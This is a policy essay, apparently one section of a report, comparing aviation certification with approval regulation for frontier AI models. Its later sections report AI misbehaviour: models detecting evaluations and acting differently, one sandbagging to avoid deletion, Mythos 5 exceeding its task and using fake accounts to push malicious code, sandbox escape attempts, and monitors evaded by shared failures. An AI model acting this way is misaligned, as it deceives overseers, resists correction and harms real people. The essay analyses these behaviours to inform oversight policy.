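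The previous model is a tempting baseline but a bad one. Suppose the authority let each new model be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last. New versions of Mythos came out about 11 weeks apart in 2026, or 4.7 times a year. At that rate the danger would grow by a factor of:

1.1^4.7 ≈ 1.6 in one year, and 1.1^14.2 ≈ 3.9 in three years

Every model would pass. The authority would have to keep comparing new models with the same fixed reference, such as people working without AI.

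Special conditions could help an AI authority write its first standards, one model at a time, and officials could apply those standards to the next developer's model too. But officials can't use the procedure to decide how much danger to accept when they have nothing to compare that danger with.

Another method comes from medicine, where the US drug regulator often approves cancer drugs on *surrogate endpoints*, early signs such as a shrinking tumour that stand in for longer survival. Carpenter suggests that the ease of getting around a model's safeguards might serve as a similar sign for AI. Doctors can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, though experts still dispute whether some of these drugs deliver the promised benefit. A surrogate for an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

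A government can start approving products before its standards are complete. The US government issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, more than three decades before anyone worked out the one-in-a-billion limit. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. From 1906 the government could inspect and remove most drugs only after they went on sale, and in 1938 Congress required approval beforehand. Officials then developed much of the method for judging whether drugs worked before Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962.

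Carpenter would begin with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and use the experience to design stricter ones. He also expects early AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because fewer professions and companies are organised around them. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a stronger case for approval regulation of frontier AI but also recommends building up to it in stages. The lack of standards is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it seems, though an authority that starts early will make some decisions that are too strict and others that are too lenient.

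### Which changes need fresh approval

An airliner's type certificate covers a fixed design. A developer can also freeze a model's weights, but the weights don't fully determine what the model can do.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can gain ability after training. A developer can let it reason for longer, try the same problem several times, use tools or keep a memory. An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing when someone uses it. The second model would fall below the 10²⁵ line in Anthropic's proposed framework. Ansari found that existing training thresholds don't count computing done after training.

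Suppose an authority's limit for a certain kind of cyberattack is a 5 per cent chance of success, and a model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. It passes. The developer then lets the model make 100 attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Six attempts would exceed the limit, even though the developer hasn't changed the weights. In practice the attempts are only partly independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time. But an approval that covered only the weights would not account for this change.

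Aviation has a useful rule for deciding when earlier evidence is still valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains the rule using DO-330, a standard for software tools that engineers use during certification. If the tool and its environment stay the same, the approval stands. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant works out which of the old evidence is still valid and replaces the rest. Even a change that looks small counts as a change if it affects what the evidence was supposed to prove.

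Zietsman applies this to the written instructions that govern AI systems, and doubts that aviation's software methods can transfer to the models themselves. But the rule about changes doesn't require anyone to trace a model's weights. Suppose an authority has approved a hosted model together with its safeguards, its tools and a limit on computing per task. The rule might work like this:

| Change | What the developer would have to do |
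|---|---|
| The same model runs on different chips | Show that its answers and scores remain equivalent |
| A new filter replaces the old one | Show that it blocks at least as many dangerous requests |
| The developer removes a filter for vetted biologists | Get fresh approval for those users, covering misuse and stolen accounts |
| The model can now send email and buy things | Repeat the tests of conduct with the new tools |
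| The model may make 100 attempts instead of one | Repeat the tests of dangerous abilities |
| A customer trains the model further on its own documents | Repeat the tests of the safeguards and of any ability the training could improve |
| The developer trains a new model | Apply for full approval |

The row on vetted biologists describes a case much like that of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The two would need separate approvals, because the evidence that Fable is safe for the public depends on safeguards that Mythos lacks.

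Further training by a customer, known as *fine-tuning*, is harder to police. Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, although controls on the hosting platform may survive. In aviation, a company that makes a major change to another company's approved aircraft design needs a *supplemental type certificate*. An authority could hardly review every company that fine-tunes a model, but it could approve a range of permitted fine-tuning and make the host enforce it.

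Frequent small updates would also overwhelm an authority that reviewed each one. Zietsman cites a solution from medical software, where a manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it expects to make and the performance that would trigger a new application. An AI developer could release updates without waiting for review as long as the results stayed within agreed limits. The developer should compare each update with the version the authority approved, rather than with the previous update, or many harmless-looking changes could add up to a different product.

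This depends on tests that would reveal an unexpected new ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A model that can browse the web and write programs can also find or make tools that nobody listed. The approved configuration would be fairly clear for a customer-service assistant, but much less clear for an agent with unrestricted use of a computer.

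### Ten thousand tests and millions of users

Every aircraft has a *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Licensed pilots learn to stay inside it. A general-purpose model has no such envelope, and its users need no licence.

Even with perfectly realistic tests, the number of users creates a problem. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. If 5 million people each give it 10 tasks a day, the tests still allow for:

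5,000,000 × 10 × 3/10,000 = 15,000 failures a day

The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 150 million runs without a failure.

No one could run a comparable number of tests on an airliner, but computers can run many AI tests at once, and developers already handle records on this scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, many from training and testing, for signs of internet access. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged.

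But a failure counts only if someone notices it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that included a fourth break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its counts of models cheating in tests as minimum figures because its automatic monitor may miss some cases (UK AISI, 2026). If a monitor detects only half of the failures, 10,000 runs with no detected failures support a limit of 6 failures in 10,000 rather than 3.

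The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, and it doesn't hold when somebody is looking for a failure. Carpenter cites a 2023 experiment in which one language model often got past another's safeguards in fewer than twenty tries. Safeguards have improved since then, but an attacker still needs only one success. Testing a model on thousands of ordinary requests shows little about how long a determined person would take to get past its safeguards.

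Aviation guards against hijackers largely by screening passengers and locking the cockpit door, not by proving that an airliner would be harmless in a hijacker's hands. The closest equivalent in AI is to restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This restriction weakens the main attraction of a general-purpose product, but only for a small part of what the product can do.

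Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the variety of uses is a reason to rely much less on approval before release. In Stoica (2026), *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, he argues that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, and asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that "did not even exist at the time of certification". He would instead have independent assessors continuously monitor AI systems in real-world use, with heavier duties for systems with more impact and autonomy. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get some legal protection.

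Stoica is right about new tools, and requiring approval for each one would only partly solve the problem. His comparison with people is less convincing. Society doesn't lock up everyone who could commit a crime, but, as he acknowledges, it does test doctors and drivers before licensing them. The threat of prison also deters many people, but a model can't go to prison. A company can pay damages, but it couldn't pay enough to cover a catastrophe that killed millions.

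He accepts tests before release as a baseline, so he disagrees with the supporters of certification mainly about how much should depend on those tests. He is also co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models. He would presumably benefit from a rule requiring continuous evaluation, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Aviation authorities already combine approval with monitoring. They approve a design, then collect reports from service and order repairs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends something similar for AI. It describes tests before release as necessary, but recommends putting more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring developers to renew their authorisation. Renewal would be stricter than aviation's practice, since aircraft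 type certificates don't expire. It seems right for AI models because users keep finding new ways to misuse them.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2026 the best models often recognised that they were, or might be, in a test. This undermines certification more than any other difference between aircraft and AI, because an authority reviews test results to predict what will happen in service.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model follows its developer's intentions. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

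Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 is narrower because it counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a real choice. Anthropic got it with tools that read the model's internal state. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The figures from UK AISI and Anthropic aren't comparable, because a model can consider that it is in a test without changing what it does. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse. A regulator would need this information to correct a test result.

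Asking the model whether it knows it is being tested, or reading what it writes, doesn't solve the problem. In tests by UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Someone who counted only the disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

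*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of an OpenAI model. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, the share of cases in which it covertly took a forbidden action rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such thoughts, the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The model was much older than today's, so a regulator couldn't apply these numbers to Mythos 5.2. But they show that a test can understate a model's rate of misbehaviour by nearly half when the model recognises that it is being tested.

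Tests of ability can also give false results. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test to avoid being deleted.

An aircraft can't recognise that it is being tested. When engineers bend a wing in a hangar, the metal responds as it would to the same load in flight. The test can still mislead them if the wing differs from the ones that airlines will fly, so inspectors check that it conforms to the drawings. An AI model can recognise a test and behave differently after release, even if its weights are identical. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. AI models have become better at recognising tests as their general ability has grown, without anyone having to add that skill.

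Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

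UK AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

A model's bad behaviour in a test is hard to dismiss on the grounds that the model thought nobody involved was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. A failed test of conduct is therefore fairly strong evidence against a model. Passing is only weak evidence in its favour, which is a problem for certification because certification depends on passed tests.

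Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognized the test. In aviation, a manufacturer and an authority can usually settle such a dispute with another test, but an AI model might recognize that test too.

Testers can make the simulated files and tools more realistic, because inconsistencies reveal that it is a test. They can look inside the model for signs of suspicion and compare its behaviour with and without those signs. They can also monitor the model in real use. OpenAI, for example, checks its models during training and internal use as well as in fixed tests.

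Monitoring is also vulnerable because it often depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from their pre-release testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects models' awareness of being tested to become harder to detect as they improve. Until testers can measure how this awareness changes behaviour, an authority should probably treat good behaviour in tests as supporting evidence and rely more on safeguards that would work even if the model behaved badly.

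### Forty releases in one certification

The 787 took eight years and five months to certify. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 40 versions of Mythos in that time. This is why *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls testing before release a "moving target".

A long certification process suits aircraft because a manufacturer may sell the same design for decades. A few extra years of checking add little to the cost of each aircraft and can benefit everyone who flies in it. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so an authority that took even six months to check each one would leave developers little time to sell it.

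Slow approval can also delay safety improvements. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 tried to get out of its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did. If those results reflect real behaviour, a long review of Mythos 5.2 would have kept customers on the riskier model. The delays to the 737-10 also postponed the safety improvements to older 737s.

The rules for testing AI would also have to change as models improve. An applicant for an airliner's certificate can normally rely on the rules in force when it applied, for up to five years. That would be too long for AI, because a model trained in 2026 would have little trouble with tests from 2021. An AI authority could freeze its rules for a few weeks, to be fair to a developer with a finished model, but would need to revise them between releases.

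Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how much time a review can gain. UK AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months (UK AISI, 2026). So if an authority held back a closed model for half a year because of its hacking ability, criminals might be able to download something comparable before the review ended.

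A review can still be useful, because a few months can be enough to repair the software that a new model can attack. The authority should therefore decide in weeks, which is possible only if its testers work alongside the developer's before the model is finished. In aviation, much of the years-long process is building and flying the aircraft, which AI testers don't have to wait for.

### Grounding something that anyone can copy

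The FAA can ground a fleet because it knows where the aircraft are, since they are large, carry registration numbers and need airports. A hosted model is even easier to stop, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, no official can find every copy, and a corrected version replaces an old one only if its owner installs it.

A developer of open-weight models would therefore have to prove more before release, because it couldn't fix its mistakes afterwards. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. The model's refusal of dangerous requests would be weak evidence of safety, and the authority would need to know what the model can do after somebody has fine-tuned it to comply.

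Stoica's continuous assessment is weakest for models that people run on their own computers. Independent assessors can study how people use a hosted model if the company gives them access, but nobody sees most of what people do with their own copies. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

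A staged release would give an authority some evidence from service. The developer could offer the model as a hosted product for several months, fix what went wrong and publish the weights only if nothing serious had happened. Open-weight developers would lose some of their appeal, and the authority still wouldn't learn what users might do without safeguards. But publishing the weights can't be undone, so it is reasonable to do it last.

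Refusing approval is also less final for a model than for an aircraft. Carpenter notes that a failed drug mostly goes unused, whereas somebody might steal and use an unapproved model. The developer might also use the model in its own research. An authority would therefore have to check the company's security and its internal use, even for models that never go on sale.

A country can refuse to let an unsafe airliner land, but it can't easily keep out an AI model distributed as a file. Carpenter expects common international rules to matter more for AI than for medicines, because developers might move to countries with lighter rules and the harm could still spread everywhere. He also sees a drawback to common rules, since countries that try different ones can learn from each other. Aviation authorities compromise by validating each other's work, but that took decades of shared experience and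 fairly similar standards.

### Learning before the first disaster

Aviation became safe partly by investigating its failures. This was a terrible way to learn, but each crash killed at most a few hundred people, and the investigation helped protect everyone who flew afterwards. If the first serious AI failure killed millions, an investigation would come far too late.

Carpenter explains the difficulty with a simple model from insurance. The total harm over a period is the sum of the costs of all the events in it:

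X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

Here N is the number of events and each Y is the cost of one of them. An insurer needs to estimate both. For an airliner, the number of people on board and on the ground nearby roughly limits each Y, so the authority can concentrate on making N small, which it does through the one-in-a-billion limit. For AI, a failure of the same general kind might do no harm or bring down a power grid, and past incidents are a poor guide to the largest possible Y.

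People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter calls the Lucretius problem. He recommends "speculative pathology", meaning working out in detail how unprecedented disasters might unfold, as military planners do in war games. He adds that a frightening story shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest rule, and that people should also consider how humanity would respond. This warning is sensible, because almost any technology would fail a test if officials imagined possible disasters without considering how people could defend against them.

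People can still learn a good deal from smaller failures. Aviation companies must report many occurrences that hurt nobody, and authorities share the information. The UK AISI incident shows how this could work for AI. The institute published a report in August 2026, and in October both it and Anthropic published detailed investigations. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. UK AISI and Anthropic published their findings voluntarily, but a legal duty to report would also cover organisations that would rather keep quiet.

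An authority shouldn't count on learning everything after approval, however. The US drug regulator often asks companies for further studies once a medicine is on sale. Carpenter cites research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. A company has less reason to finish the studies quickly once its drug is approved. If an AI authority approved models on the promise of later tests, it would need the power to withdraw approval when developers didn't deliver them.

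An AI authority could now adopt a version of aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, because the rule doesn't require a record of accidents. A developer testing a model's ability to hack would have to show that one wrong setting couldn't connect the model to the internet. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened after a misconfiguration of this kind, in tests built by the same outside partner.

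A second safeguard, like an airliner's backup hydraulic system, helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a separate monitor would catch 99 per cent of the same requests. If their failures are independent, one request in 10,000 gets through. If the same wording gets past both, as many as one in 100 could. Developers often use one frontier model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may well fail on the same requests.
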